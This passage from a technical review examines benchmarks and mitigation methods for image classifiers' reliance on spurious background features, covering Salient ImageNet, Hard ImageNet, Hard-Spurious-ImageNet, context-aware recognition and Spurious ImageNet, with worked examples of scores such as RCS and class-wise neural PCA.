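They describe the trends as similar to the original ones, which is true of 11 of the 15 classes. For the bulbul, a songbird, the two losses differ by one photograph. For the jacamar, the coucal and the house finch, unlike in the original trends, noise on the bird does more damage than noise on its surroundings. These 15 classes were chosen as clear examples of reliance on spurious features, so the three reversals suggest that comparing regions at the same σ can be misleading.

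Matching the total noise also biases the comparison. If a duck's head gets as much total noise as the larger lake around it, the noise at each pixel of the head is much heavier, and it may destroy the head while the lake stays recognisable. Equal total noise therefore favours the conclusion that the object matters, while equal σ favours the surroundings. The wok and drake results are convincing because they hold under both methods.

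### Salient ImageNet-1M

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the judgements to all 1,000 classes. Workers labelled 4,370 of the 5,000 neural features core and 630 spurious, and 357 classes had at least one spurious feature. About one in eight features were spurious, close to the one in seven in the first study, so its unusual choice of 232 classes had not distorted that share much.

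The same neural feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, a feature that appears to respond to mountains is core for "valley" and "volcano" but spurious for "marmot", "ski" and "alpine ibex".

The larger dataset also needed masks for more photographs, so the researchers checked the top 260 for each feature instead of the top 65. Workers saw 15 of the 260 and judged whether all the heatmaps showed the same thing. 96.5% of core features passed, but only 86.8% of spurious ones did. The "1M" in the name refers to the roughly 1.1 million core masks that passed.

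The University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset* website gives a much higher figure of 6,405,835 masks, exactly five for each of ImageNet's 1,281,167 training photographs. Most of these masks are unchecked. Because each map is rescaled so that its highest value is 1, a photograph that barely contains a feature still gets a full-strength mask for it.

The test set consists of the 65 photographs with the highest activations for each feature, 226,946 in total. They come from ImageNet's training data, so an ordinary ImageNet classifier has already trained on them with their correct labels. This partly explains why a ResNet-50 classifies 92.2% of them correctly before any noise is added, compared with about 76% of ImageNet's validation set. Having trained on a photograph might also help a network classify it correctly under noise that would cause an error on a new one.

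### The revised scores

Singla and colleagues recognised three faults in the original scores. Core and spurious accuracy were measured on different photographs, the spurious masks were less reliable, and core and spurious masks often overlapped, so a background mask could also cover much of the object.

In the revised version, both scores use only photographs with a core mask. The researchers merge the core masks and expand the merged mask by up to 30 pixels in each direction, because the raw masks often missed parts of the object. Everything outside the expanded mask now counts as the spurious region.

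This removes the overlap but changes what the test measures. The scores no longer use separate masks for the 630 features that workers judged to be spurious. Noise covers the whole area outside the core, whether it contains a predictive cue, a blank wall or a part of the object that none of the five features covered. The revised scores are therefore closer to a background test such as ImageNet-9 than to a test of particular spurious features.

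With these changes, ResNet-50 lost 7.8 points from noise outside the core region and 34.6 points from noise on it. The second loss is more than four times as large, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier conclusion that networks don't distinguish between core and spurious regions. The new test covers many classes with no known spurious feature, so the earlier results for particular classes such as "drake" could still be correct.

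The paper also introduces a combined score, Relative Core Sensitivity (RCS). A network that copes well with noise loses little accuracy wherever the noise falls, so its two scores will be close together whatever it relies on. RCS adjusts for this by dividing the gap by the largest gap possible at that average accuracy:

RCS = (core accuracy − spurious accuracy) / (2 × min(a, 1 − a))

Here a is the average of the two accuracies. ResNet-50 has a core accuracy of 84.5% and a spurious accuracy of 57.6%, so a is 71.05%. Since no accuracy can exceed 100%, the largest possible gap with that average is 2 × (100 − 71.05) = 57.9 points. The actual gap is 26.9 points, so the RCS is 26.9 / 57.9 = 0.46. A higher RCS means the network depends more on the core. The formula comes from *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds* (2022), which applied it to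 a smaller dataset with object masks.

### Transformers and CLIP

The researchers tested 42 networks. Vision transformers had an average RCS of 0.23, compared with 0.41 for convolutional networks, and CLIP's transformers scored lowest. The paper concludes that transformers are more sensitive to spurious features and that CLIP's are highly susceptible to them. The table shows a selection of these networks, and its last column divides the loss from noise on the core region by the loss from noise outside it. DeiT is a transformer trained with heavily altered copies of its images.

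| Model | Accuracy without noise | Lost with noise outside the core | Lost with noise on the core | RCS | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 7.8 | 34.6 | 0.46 | 4.5 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 95.8% | 1.1 | 4.1 | 0.22 | 3.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 88.7% | 5.2 | 17.2 | 0.27 | 3.3 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 68.7% | 12.9 | 37.5 | 0.28 | 2.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 73.1% | 7.7 | 17.3 | 0.12 | 2.2 |

DeiT-B/16 lost 1.1 points when noise covered everything outside the core, much less than ResNet-50 did, yet its RCS is less than half of ResNet-50's. This ranking depends on how RCS adjusts for average accuracy. When a network's average accuracy is above 50%, RCS equals the difference between its error rates with noise on the core and with noise outside it, divided by their sum. Both rates include photographs the network misclassified before noise was added. For DeiT-B/16, such photographs account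 for 4.2 of the 5.4 points of error with noise outside the core, which enlarges the divisor and lowers the score.

The ratio of losses excludes these earlier errors, and by that measure DeiT-B/16 and ResNet-50 are much closer. Transformers still tend to have lower ratios, with most of them below 4 and most of the convolutional networks above it. They seem to depend somewhat more on the surroundings *relative to* the object. In absolute terms, however, many of them lose less accuracy than ResNet-50 when the surroundings become noisy.

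CLIP's transformers score low on both measures. The researchers suggest that comparing images with text adds another source of spurious cues, but they did not test this. CLIP was also at a disadvantage because most of the other networks were trained on these photographs. The comparison with CLIP's own ResNets is fairer, and the transformers score lower there too.

Two networks with similar ordinary accuracy can have quite different core accuracies. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 classified 87.2% and 87.6% of the photographs correctly, but their core accuracies were 91.2% and 81.9%. EfficientNet-B4 was 4.0 points more accurate when noise covered the surroundings, possibly because the noise hid other objects that the network might have labeled instead.

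### Core Risk Minimization

Salient ImageNet-1M also has a training set, which contains the 1,054,221 photographs that are not in the test set. Singla and colleagues used it for a mitigation method, Core Risk Minimization (CoRM). The network learns from pictures with noise everywhere except on the core:

x + z ⊙ (1 − c)

The mask c is 1 on the core and 0 elsewhere, so the object stays free of noise. If c is 1 everywhere, no noise is added and the method is the same as ordinary training. The researchers wanted this option because context is sometimes the best evidence, as when a flame hides most of a matchstick.

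Networks trained only on noisy pictures did worse on clean ones, so the researchers added the noise to a random half of the batches. They also tried saliency regularization, which penalises a network if small changes outside the core would strongly affect its training loss. The results are averages over four ResNet-50s for each method:

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
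|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 0.62 |
| Noise outside the core | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 0.69 |
| Saliency regularization | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 0.63 |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 0.76 |

The combination raised core accuracy by 11.8 points, well above the variation between runs (about 2 to 3 points). The 0.6-point gain on clean photographs is smaller than that variation, so it is weak evidence of an improvement.

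It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from a change in what the network relies on. The networks trained with the same kind of noise that the test uses, and the masks for both came from the same robust model, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with noise around an object. A general tolerance of noise would have raised spurious accuracy too. Spurious accuracy instead fell by 3.1 points, which counts against this explanation, but the fall is about as large as the variation between runs. Training another network with noise in randomly placed regions and testing these networks on ImageNet-9's swapped backgrounds would both help to settle the question.

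The ordinary ResNet-50 in the first row of the table lost 22.4 points from noise outside the core, nearly three times as much as the ready-made ResNet-50 in the previous table. Its RCS is still higher, 0.62 against 0.46, because noise on the core did even more damage. It had trained for only 15 passes through the data, without the usual random crops, and had never seen the test photographs. RCS evidently depends strongly on such details, so it is risky to use it to compare networks that were trained differently.

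### One robust network's features

Every mask in Salient ImageNet shows where one robust ResNet-50 responds. Ordinary classifiers may use other features, or use the same ones to a different degree. The 2022 paper lists the points that four ordinary networks lost when noise covered individual spurious features, of which these are examples:

| Class | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B7 | ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
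|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loggerhead turtle | 73.8 | 35.4 | 30.8 | 53.8 |
| Three-toed sloth | 64.6 | 24.6 | 4.6 | 67.7 |
| Mountain tent | 47.7 | 10.8 | 20.0 | 75.4 |
| Police van | 44.6 | 16.9 | 13.8 | 3.1 |

Most of the losses are substantial, so other classifiers also seem to use the features found in the robust network to some extent. But the losses vary so much in size that finding a feature in the robust network is weak evidence of how strongly any particular classifier depends on it. Some of the variation arises because some classifiers tolerate noise better than others. ViT-B/32 lost less than ResNet-50 in nearly all of the listed examples, although the paper ranks transformers as the more sensitive group.

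Other studies give better evidence that classifiers tend to share weaknesses. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang and Moayeri (2022) compared the accuracy of 89 models on photographs with and without strong spurious cues, and found that the models' biases in each class were highly correlated. Neuhaus and colleagues found that most of the features they detected in a different robust network affected a wide range of ordinary networks.

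However, adversarial training may itself increase reliance on spurious features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain this with a simple linear model and an attacker who can alter the input only by a limited amount. The attacker can concentrate the whole change on the core features if the model uses only those, but has to spread it more thinly if the model also uses spurious ones, so adversarial training rewards the use of both. This holds when the limit is on the total size of the change, as it was for Singla and Feizi's network. When the limit is only on the largest change to any single value, the attacker can alter extra features without altering the others any less, and the effect appears only if the spurious features vary on a larger scale than the core ones.

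Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on five datasets, including ImageNet-9 and Salient ImageNet-1M, and found that the adversarially trained networks generally relied more on backgrounds. On Salient ImageNet-1M, the evidence is mixed. Singla and colleagues report that adversarial training lowered the average RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, but the whole drop comes from the two networks trained against the stronger attack. The two trained against the weaker attack scored slightly higher than their ordinary counterparts.

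If the robust network does rely more on backgrounds, some of the 630 spurious features may matter little to ordinary classifiers. Anyone can check this by testing a listed feature on the classifier in question. Features that ordinary classifiers use but the robust network doesn't use are harder to address, because they have no masks.

### Sensitivity and harm

Neuhaus and colleagues mainly object that noise does not show whether a spurious feature is harmful in their sense, meaning that it triggers the class prediction on its own. Every photograph in the drake test contains a duck. If noise on the water makes the network fail, the network may predict "drake" only when both duck and water are present. It would then miss ducks on land, but it would not label an empty pond "drake". Another network might predict "drake" for any pond, and the noise test could give both networks the same score.

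Singla and colleagues did one analysis without noise that comes closer to the question. For each class, they compared the neural features of photographs that the robust ResNet-50 wrongly assigned to it with those of photographs it correctly assigned. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned photographs had stronger spurious features and weaker core features, which suggests that the spurious features caused the mistakes. For example, the network labelled a photograph of a fireboat "airship", apparently because of a cloudy sky.

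In 17 classes the pattern was the opposite, and spurious features seemed to help. For example, the network correctly labelled a photograph in which most of the matchstick lay outside the frame, because it recognised the flame. In more than 200 other classes, core and spurious features were either both stronger or both weaker in the misclassified photographs, so the comparison does not separate their effects. The analysis covers only the robust network.

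## Removing and moving the object in Hard ImageNet

For 15 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, workers judged all five inspected neural features of the robust ResNet-50 to be spurious. Salient ImageNet-1M makes its object masks from core features, so these classes had no masks. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi paid people to outline the objects for *Hard ImageNet* (2022), then used the outlines to test how classifiers behave when the object is removed. Two later papers address the same problem by moving the object within the image and by classifying it separately from its surroundings.

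### Fifteen classes without a core feature

The classes are dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt, ski, sunglasses, swimming cap, balance beam, horizontal bar, patio, hockey puck, miniskirt, space bar, volleyball, baseball player and snorkel. For "dog sled", the five neural features responded to trees, dogs and snow, and for "patio" they responded to windows, the house and garden furniture. These aren't necessarily the 15 classes with the strongest spurious cues, since the selection used five features of one network.

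Workers on Mechanical Turk outlined the objects in 19,097 training and 750 validation photographs. To qualify, they had to reach an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.65 on a set of trial images. IoU is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover, so two masks of 100 pixels that share 80 have an IoU of 80/120, or 0.67. Five workers outlined each validation photograph, and a pixel counts as part of the object if most of them included it.

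Moayeri and colleagues compared Hard ImageNet's objects with those in RIVAL10, a set of more typical photographs from 20 ImageNet classes that also has object masks. Hard ImageNet's objects take up much less of the picture and are often off-centre. The standard ImageNet test resizes each photograph and keeps only its central square, which removed at most a quarter of any RIVAL10 object but cut out some Hard ImageNet objects entirely. Howler monkeys and baseball players, however, are fairly large and central. The researchers suspect that the foliage around the monkeys and the grass and dirt of the baseball field are very easy to recognise.

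*Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) later measured object size and position across all 1,000 classes, using ImageNet's bounding boxes. On average, an object's box fills about half the picture. Balance beams have the smallest boxes of any class and volleyballs are the furthest from the centre, and both are Hard ImageNet classes.

### Removing the object

If a classifier still gives the original label after the object has gone, it must be using something else in the picture. Moayeri and colleagues removed objects in three ways:

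- They filled the object's outline with grey.
- They filled the rectangle around the object with grey.
- They tiled that rectangle with a neighbouring piece of the photograph, as in ImageNet-9.

The grey outline is the weakest of these tests because it leaves the object's shape visible, as Neuhaus and colleagues warned. Sunglasses, for example, become a sunglasses-shaped grey patch on a face.

The table shows how often four ordinary ImageNet classifiers gave the original label. Swin and ConViT are transformers, and the other two are convolutional networks.

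| Model | Photographs | Unaltered | Grey outline | Grey rectangle | Tiled rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Hard ImageNet | 80.6% | 61.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| Swin | RIVAL10 | 87.0% | 30.1% | 25.2% | 18.5% |
| ConViT | Hard ImageNet | 79.9% | 60.1% | 60.0% | 55.9% |
| ConViT | RIVAL10 | 85.7% | 21.6% | 25.3% | 16.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | Hard ImageNet | 57.7% | 37.1% | 30.1% | 29.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | RIVAL10 | 78.7% | 7.6% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
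| VGG-16 | Hard ImageNet | 71.8% | 46.6% | 41.4% | 42.9% |
| VGG-16 | RIVAL10 | 76.7% | 6.9% | 3.0% | 3.4% |

DenseNet-161 still gave the original label for 29.7% of the Hard ImageNet photographs when the object was tiled over, compared with 2.7% of the RIVAL10 ones. Swin did so for 59.3% of the Hard ImageNet photographs, nearly three-quarters of its accuracy on the unaltered ones. The visible outline explains little of this. Replacing the grey outline with a grey rectangle lowered accuracy on Hard ImageNet by another 7.0 points for DenseNet-161 and another 5.3 for VGG-16, but it hardly affected the two transformers.

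Some of the difference between the two sets comes from object size. Removing a hockey puck leaves almost the whole photograph, while removing a large animal leaves much less of it. The comparison still shows that these classifiers often don't need the object, but it doesn't establish that a given area of background is more informative in Hard ImageNet.

### Noise and heatmaps

The benchmark's second score, relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), comes from *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, the paper that introduced RIVAL10. Like the RCS score for Salient ImageNet-1M, it divides the gap between the two noisy accuracies by the largest gap possible, but it uses hand-drawn object masks. If a network classifies 60% of the photographs correctly with noise on the object and 50% with noise on the background, the average is 55%, so the largest possible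 gap is 90 points and the RFS is −10/90, or −0.11. A negative score means that noise on the background lowered accuracy more.

The third score measures how well a heatmap matches the object. Moayeri and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, kept the pixels with values above 0.5 and calculated their IoU with the object mask.

| Model | RFS, Hard ImageNet | RFS, RIVAL10 | Heatmap IoU, Hard ImageNet | Heatmap IoU, RIVAL10 |
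|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | −0.01 | 0.44 | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| ConViT | −0.12 | 0.31 | 22.4% | 35.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | −0.26 | 0.40 | 18.1% | 44.0% |
| VGG-16 | −0.53 | 0.80 | 16.8% | 30.1% |

All four networks score lower on Hard ImageNet by both measures, but object size affects both measures. The RFS values in the table come from noise of the same strength at every pixel, which exaggerates the importance of a large background, as it did in Salient ImageNet. When Moayeri and colleagues used equal total noise, most of the gap between the two sets remained, but it largely disappeared for networks with a retrained last layer when the noise was weak.

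Heatmap IoU is also harder to raise when the object is small. If a snorkel covers 2% of the picture and the highlighted area covers 10%, the IoU can't exceed 20%, even if the whole snorkel is highlighted. Swin did well on the unaltered photographs, so its very low scores on both sets suggest that Grad-CAM works badly on that network. The removal tests are therefore the best evidence of the three.

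### Retraining with the masks

Moayeri and colleagues hoped the masks would also help reduce models' reliance on spurious features. They gave a ResNet-50 and a small DeiT a new last layer for the 15 classes and trained only that layer. They did this in the ordinary way, with Core Risk Minimization (CoRM), with deep feature reweighting (DFR), or with both. CoRM needs masks. For the balanced set of photographs that DFR needs, they took the 100 training photographs of each class with the strongest spurious features and the 100 with the weakest, as measured by the robust network's activations.

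| Network | Training | Unaltered | Grey outline | Tiled rectangle | RFS | Heatmap IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | Ordinary | 96.8% | 84.2% | 81.2% | −0.19 | 20.9% |
| DeiT | CoRM | 96.4% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 0.02 | 21.6% |
| DeiT | DFR | 96.7% | 81.3% | 77.9% | −0.20 | 21.6% |
| DeiT | Both | 96.5% | 82.4% | 77.8% | −0.10 | 22.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 94.3% | 75.9% | 67.4% | −0.18 | 18.4% |
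| ResNet-50 | CoRM | 92.9% | 76.2% | 68.3% | −0.08 | 20.4% |
| ResNet-50 | DFR | 94.4% | 73.5% | 66.7% | −0.27 | 18.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Both | 91.3% | 72.6% | 63.9% | −0.23 | 20.4% |

The paper overstates the benefits of the two methods when it says they can considerably reduce reliance on spurious features and improve every measure. No method improved every measure for the ResNet-50, and DFR lowered its RFS from −0.18 to −0.27. With both methods, the share of photographs still given their original label after tiling fell by 3.5 points (26 of 750 photographs), but accuracy on unaltered photographs also fell by 2.9 points (22 photographs). Much of the apparent improvement may therefore just come from the classifier becoming less accurate. DeiT's results are better because its accuracy on unaltered photographs barely changed, but it still gave the original label for more than three-quarters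 of the photographs without the object.

### Moving the object in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet

The objects in Hard ImageNet are small, off-centre and surrounded by strong cues all at once, so the dataset can't show which of these causes the difficulty. *SI-Score* (2021) had already varied the size, position and rotation of objects pasted onto backgrounds. Fatima and colleagues varied size and position along with the background in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet.

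The rectangle around each object was cut out, and a neural network filled the hole with plausible scenery. The rectangle was then resized to a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide and pasted onto a background 224 pixels wide, either in the centre or in the top right corner. The background was either the object's own filled-in scene or a random one. This gives 12 combinations of size, position and background, each with 50 test images per class. The smallest object rectangle covers 6.25% of the picture and the largest 25%.

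| Network | Rectangle width | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 112 pixels | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 84 pixels | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 56 pixels | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 112 pixels | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 84 pixels | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
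| ConvNeXt-Base | 56 pixels | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |

On ordinary photographs, this ResNet-50 scores 76.1% and ConvNeXt-Base scores 85.9%. Shrinking the object lowers both networks' accuracy much more than moving it to the corner. The background also matters more as the object shrinks. A random background removed 29% of the ResNet-50's accuracy on large central objects and 77% of its accuracy on small ones.

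Misleading backgrounds don't cause all of that loss. A rectangle cut from a picture of a lake has more noticeable edges when pasted into a kitchen than when pasted back into the same lake. ImageNet-9's Mixed-Same pictures control for this better, because their backgrounds also come from another photograph. The rectangle also includes some of the object's original surroundings, which probably helps the network. Fatima and colleagues got lower accuracy when they cut along the object's outline instead, which they attributed to poor automatic outlines of small and thin objects. The loss of the surroundings could be another reason. With large central objects, switching from rectangles to outlines lowered ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy by 12.0 points on the original background and 24.5 on a random one, though two of the other four networks lost about the same amount on both.

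Heavier data augmentation, which trains a network on more strongly altered copies of its pictures, raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs to 80.3% and helped with every object on its own background. But it lowered accuracy on large objects in the corner of a random background from 46.6% to 36.4%.

A second version pairs nine dog breeds and the box turtle with backgrounds from classes, including snorkel and volleyball, that ConvNeXt-Base had often recognised without the object. A ResNet-50 classified 79.4% of the large central animals correctly on their own backgrounds and 35.6% on the paired backgrounds. It classified none of the smallest animals correctly when they were in the corner.

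The link between object size, position and spurious cues is weaker across ImageNet as a whole than in Hard ImageNet. ConvNeXt-Base tended to recognise a class from its filled-in background more often when the class's objects were small and off-centre, but Fatima and colleagues describe the correlation as rather weak.

### Training on small objects

To test mitigation methods, Fatima and colleagues built a training set with 400 pictures per class. Of these, 320 belong to what they call the easy group, where a medium or large object appears on its own background. The hard group has small and medium objects on random backgrounds, and the medium group contains the remaining combinations. The test set has equal numbers of all 12 combinations.

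| Training of the ResNet-50 | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 65.4% | 48.5% | 16.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.8% | 66.7% | 57.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 60.9% | 53.1% | 46.5% |
| DFR | 72.5% | 65.7% | 59.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning (further training with no special method) raised accuracy on the hard group by 41 points. DFR raised it another 2.2 points but lowered accuracy on the easy group by 2.3 points. Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all three groups. The researchers conclude that mitigation methods need to account for object size and position.

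Their own results suggest that better training data may be enough. When they fine-tuned the network on equal numbers of pictures from all 12 combinations, it averaged about 62% on the hard group and 75% on the easy one, better than DFR on both. It reached 75.5% on large objects in the corner of a random background, close to the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs. But the training and test pictures came from the same cut-and-paste procedure, so some of these gains may not carry over to real photographs of small objects.

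### Separating the object from its context

A different approach is to find the object before classifying it. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to methods that teach a network to ignore backgrounds, because context is sometimes the best evidence available. Their method, RCOR, classifies the object and the whole photograph separately and then chooses between the two answers:

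1. A detector draws boxes around anything that looks like an object, without naming it, and gives each box an objectness score w.
2. A classifier labels the contents of each box, with a confidence p.
3. The method keeps the box with the highest product w × p.
4. The classifier also labels the whole photograph. Its confidence is multiplied by the highest objectness score of any box, and the answer with the larger product wins.

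Suppose the detector gives a swimmer an objectness of 0.6 and the snorkel 0.25. The classifier labels the swimmer "swimming trunks" with confidence 0.5 and the snorkel "snorkel" with confidence 0.9. The products are 0.30 and 0.225, so the method keeps the swimmer. If the classifier labels the whole photograph "snorkel" with confidence 0.8, its product is 0.48 and the final answer is "snorkel".

The method raised a small ConvNeXt's accuracy from 25.7% to 37.9% on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual places and positions, but it didn't help on Hard ImageNet. In the table, SigLIP2 is a model trained on images and captions, like CLIP, and EVA-02 is a large ImageNet classifier.

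| Model on Hard ImageNet | Whole photograph | Object box only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| ConvNeXt, fine-tuned on boxes | – | 72.3% | 79.2% |
| SigLIP2 | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |
| EVA-02 | 90.0% | 86.1% | 87.3% |

In the second row, the original ConvNeXt still classified the whole photograph. Janouskova and colleagues attribute the poor results to the detector, which often picks the wrong object. To check this, they gave the detector the correct label. The combined accuracy of the fine-tuned ConvNeXt then rose to 85.5%, above the 81.3% for whole photographs.

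The detector can't be the only problem. With these better boxes, the ordinary ConvNeXt's accuracy on the object alone fell from 76.4% to 66.3%, and EVA-02's fell from 86.1% to 79.5%, although the better boxes raised both models' accuracy on ImageNet's full validation set. Accuracy on Hard ImageNet probably fell because the worse boxes often contained the swimmer or the keyboard, from which the classifier could guess the label, while the better ones contained only the snorkel or the space bar. Enlarging a tiny object also produces an unfamiliar, blurry picture, which may account for part of the drop. Fine-tuning on boxes raised the ConvNeXt's accuracy on the better boxes to 80.9%, so a network can recognise many of the objects by themselves after this training.

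### When the object is tiny or missing

If the standard central crop removes the snorkel from a photograph labelled "snorkel", a classifier can reasonably use the water, because no better evidence remains. Random crops produce more such images during training, which penalises any answer other than "snorkel". The central crop doesn't seem to affect the score much, though. Janouskova and colleagues' ConvNeXt scored 81.3% on Hard ImageNet both with and without it.

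The removal tests have a similar difficulty, because the classifier must choose from a fixed list. Given a keyboard with its space bar greyed out, a 1,000-class network could reasonably answer "computer keyboard", which is also an ImageNet class. A network with only the 15 Hard ImageNet classes has no sensible answer except "space bar", and a person with the same list would presumably choose it too. The high figures for the retrained networks are therefore weak evidence that the networks are at fault. Moayeri and colleagues considered this objection and measured the probability given to the original class instead of the final answer. That probability also fell much less on Hard ImageNet than on RIVAL10. This partly answers the objection, but the probabilities must still add up to 1, so any probability the original class loses must go to another class on the list.

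Hard-Spurious-ImageNet has the opposite problem, since the object is in the picture but may not be its main subject. If a fish in the corner fills 6% of a kitchen scene, the label "fish" is a choice made by the benchmark's designers, and a network that names something in the kitchen isn't obviously wrong. Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that some backgrounds still contain secondary objects and clutter. Nobody has reported how people label these pictures.

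The evidence against the classifier is much stronger when the object is easy to see. A central object that covers a quarter of the picture should be enough for a correct answer, yet the ResNet-50 lost 19 points when the background changed. The ConvNeXt failed on a third of the isolated Hard ImageNet objects, which also suggests that the classifier is at fault, at least where the enlarged picture is clear. Moayeri and colleagues argue that some things, such as skis and balance beams, will never fill a square photograph, so classifiers have to learn them from pictures in which they are small. Their argument still allows a classifier to use context, provided that it can also recognise a ski without the snow.

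## Photographs without the object in Spurious ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues collected 7,500 photographs for Spurious ImageNet, 75 for each of 100 ImageNet classes. Each photograph shows something that often accompanies the class, such as graffiti for "freight car", without the object itself. If a classifier still predicts the class, the feature is a harmful spurious feature. Because the object was never in these photographs, they don't have the patch or tiled rectangle that Hard ImageNet leaves when it removes an object. Neuhaus and colleagues also introduce a detection method, class-wise neural PCA, and a mitigation method based on it, SpuFix.

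### Two kinds of harm

In a spurious class extension, the classifier predicts a class from an associated feature alone, even though the object is absent. For example, it labels images of bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal these errors.

A spurious shared feature appears with two classes, but the classifier associates it with only one of them. Water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains "fireboat". This error lowers test accuracy because the test set includes photographs of fountains. The example is a little awkward because a water jet is arguably part of a fountain, so the same feature may be spurious for "fireboat" and core for "fountain".

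Classifiers label some photographs of hummingbird feeders "hummingbird", both when the feeder is empty and when bees are on it. The feeders have parts that imitate flowers, which also appear in photographs of bees. The photographs with bees are better evidence against a classifier than those of empty feeders, because "bee" is an ImageNet class and the classifier could have given the right answer.

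### Class-wise neural PCA

Singla and Feizi ranked neural features by their average contribution to a class score, which can hide a feature that appears in few of the photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues counted a feeder in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs and part of one in another 15%. Their method looks for what varies within a class, using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of finding the directions in which a set of points is most spread out. For class k, it works as follows:

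1. For each training photograph of the class, multiply every activation in the last layer by its weight for class k. These weighted activations, plus the constant b, add up to the class score.
2. Subtract the average weighted activations of the class.
3. Find the directions in which the results vary most. Each direction is a list of numbers, one per activation, with total length 1 and at right angles to all the others.
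4. Measure a photograph's position along each direction and convert it into a contribution to the class score.

A step of length 1 along a direction changes each weighted activation by the matching number in the list, so it changes the score by the sum of those numbers. This gives:

contribution of direction l = (sum of the numbers in l) × (position along l)

score of class k = sum of all contributions + average score of the class

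Suppose a network has only two activations, one for feeders with weight 0.2 and one for bills with weight 0.4, and b is 0. The class has four training photographs:

| Photograph | Activations (feeder, bill) | Weighted activations | After subtracting the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird at a feeder | 20, 8 | 4.0, 3.2 | 1.6, 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Distant bird in flight | 4, 2 | 0.8, 0.8 | −1.6, −1.2 | 1.6 |
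| Bird on a branch | 9, 7 | 1.8, 2.8 | −0.6, 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Bird half hidden by a feeder | 15, 3 | 3.0, 1.2 | 0.6, −0.8 | 4.2 |

The average weighted activations are 2.4 and 2.0, so the average score is 4.4. The photographs vary most along the direction (0.8, 0.6), where their positions are 2, −2, 0 and 0. The perpendicular direction is (−0.6, 0.8). The components of the first direction add up to 1.4, and those of the second to 0.2.

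An example photograph of an empty feeder has activations 29 and 2. Its weighted activations are 5.8 and 0.8, or 3.4 and −1.2 after subtracting the averages. Its position along the first direction is 3.4 × 0.8 − 1.2 × 0.6 = 2, which contributes 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 to the score. Its position along the second direction is −3, which contributes −0.6. Adding back the averages, which total 4.4, gives a score of 2.8 − 0.6 + 4.4 = 6.6, the same as the sum of the weighted activations, 5.8 + 0.8. The empty feeder scores higher than the bird on a branch, mostly because of the first direction.

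A direction can combine several neural features. The first direction here includes both the bill and the feeder because their activations tend to rise together in these four photographs.

### From a grey image to a human judgement

People can't tell what a direction responds to by looking at its 2,048 numbers. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore start with a plain grey image and adjust its pixels over 200 steps to make the direction's contribution as large as possible, within a limit on the total change. If a feeder appears and no bird does, the direction probably responds to feeders. Singla and Feizi instead altered photographs that already contained the feature. Both methods only work with an adversarially robust model.

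For each class, the researchers made these images for the 128 directions with the most variation in a robust ResNet-50. They kept the ten directions whose images the network gave the highest probability of belonging to the class. This step favours harmful features, because the generated image has to make the network predict the class.

A machine-learning researcher then looked at each direction's generated image, the five training photographs with the largest contributions, and heatmaps of all six images. A direction counted as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the object, the five photographs consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The researcher marked 337 directions as spurious, and a second person agreed on 322 of them,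 which came from 233 classes.

The second person checked only the 337 marked directions, so the check could remove false alarms but not find features the first person had missed. Each direction was reviewed for about four and a half seconds. The true number of harmful features in this network is therefore probably higher than 322.

### Collecting the photographs

To find the photographs, the researchers sorted the 9 million pictures in OpenImages by each direction's contribution. They first looked for pictures that would fool four classifiers at once, the robust ResNet-50 and three ordinary networks (ResNeXt101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B). For each of several classes, they checked the top 625 pictures that the robust network assigned to the class. Between 77 (hummingbird) and 179 (freight car) of these fooled all four networks and did not show the object. Some of the other pictures did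 contain the object, so these counts are not error rates.

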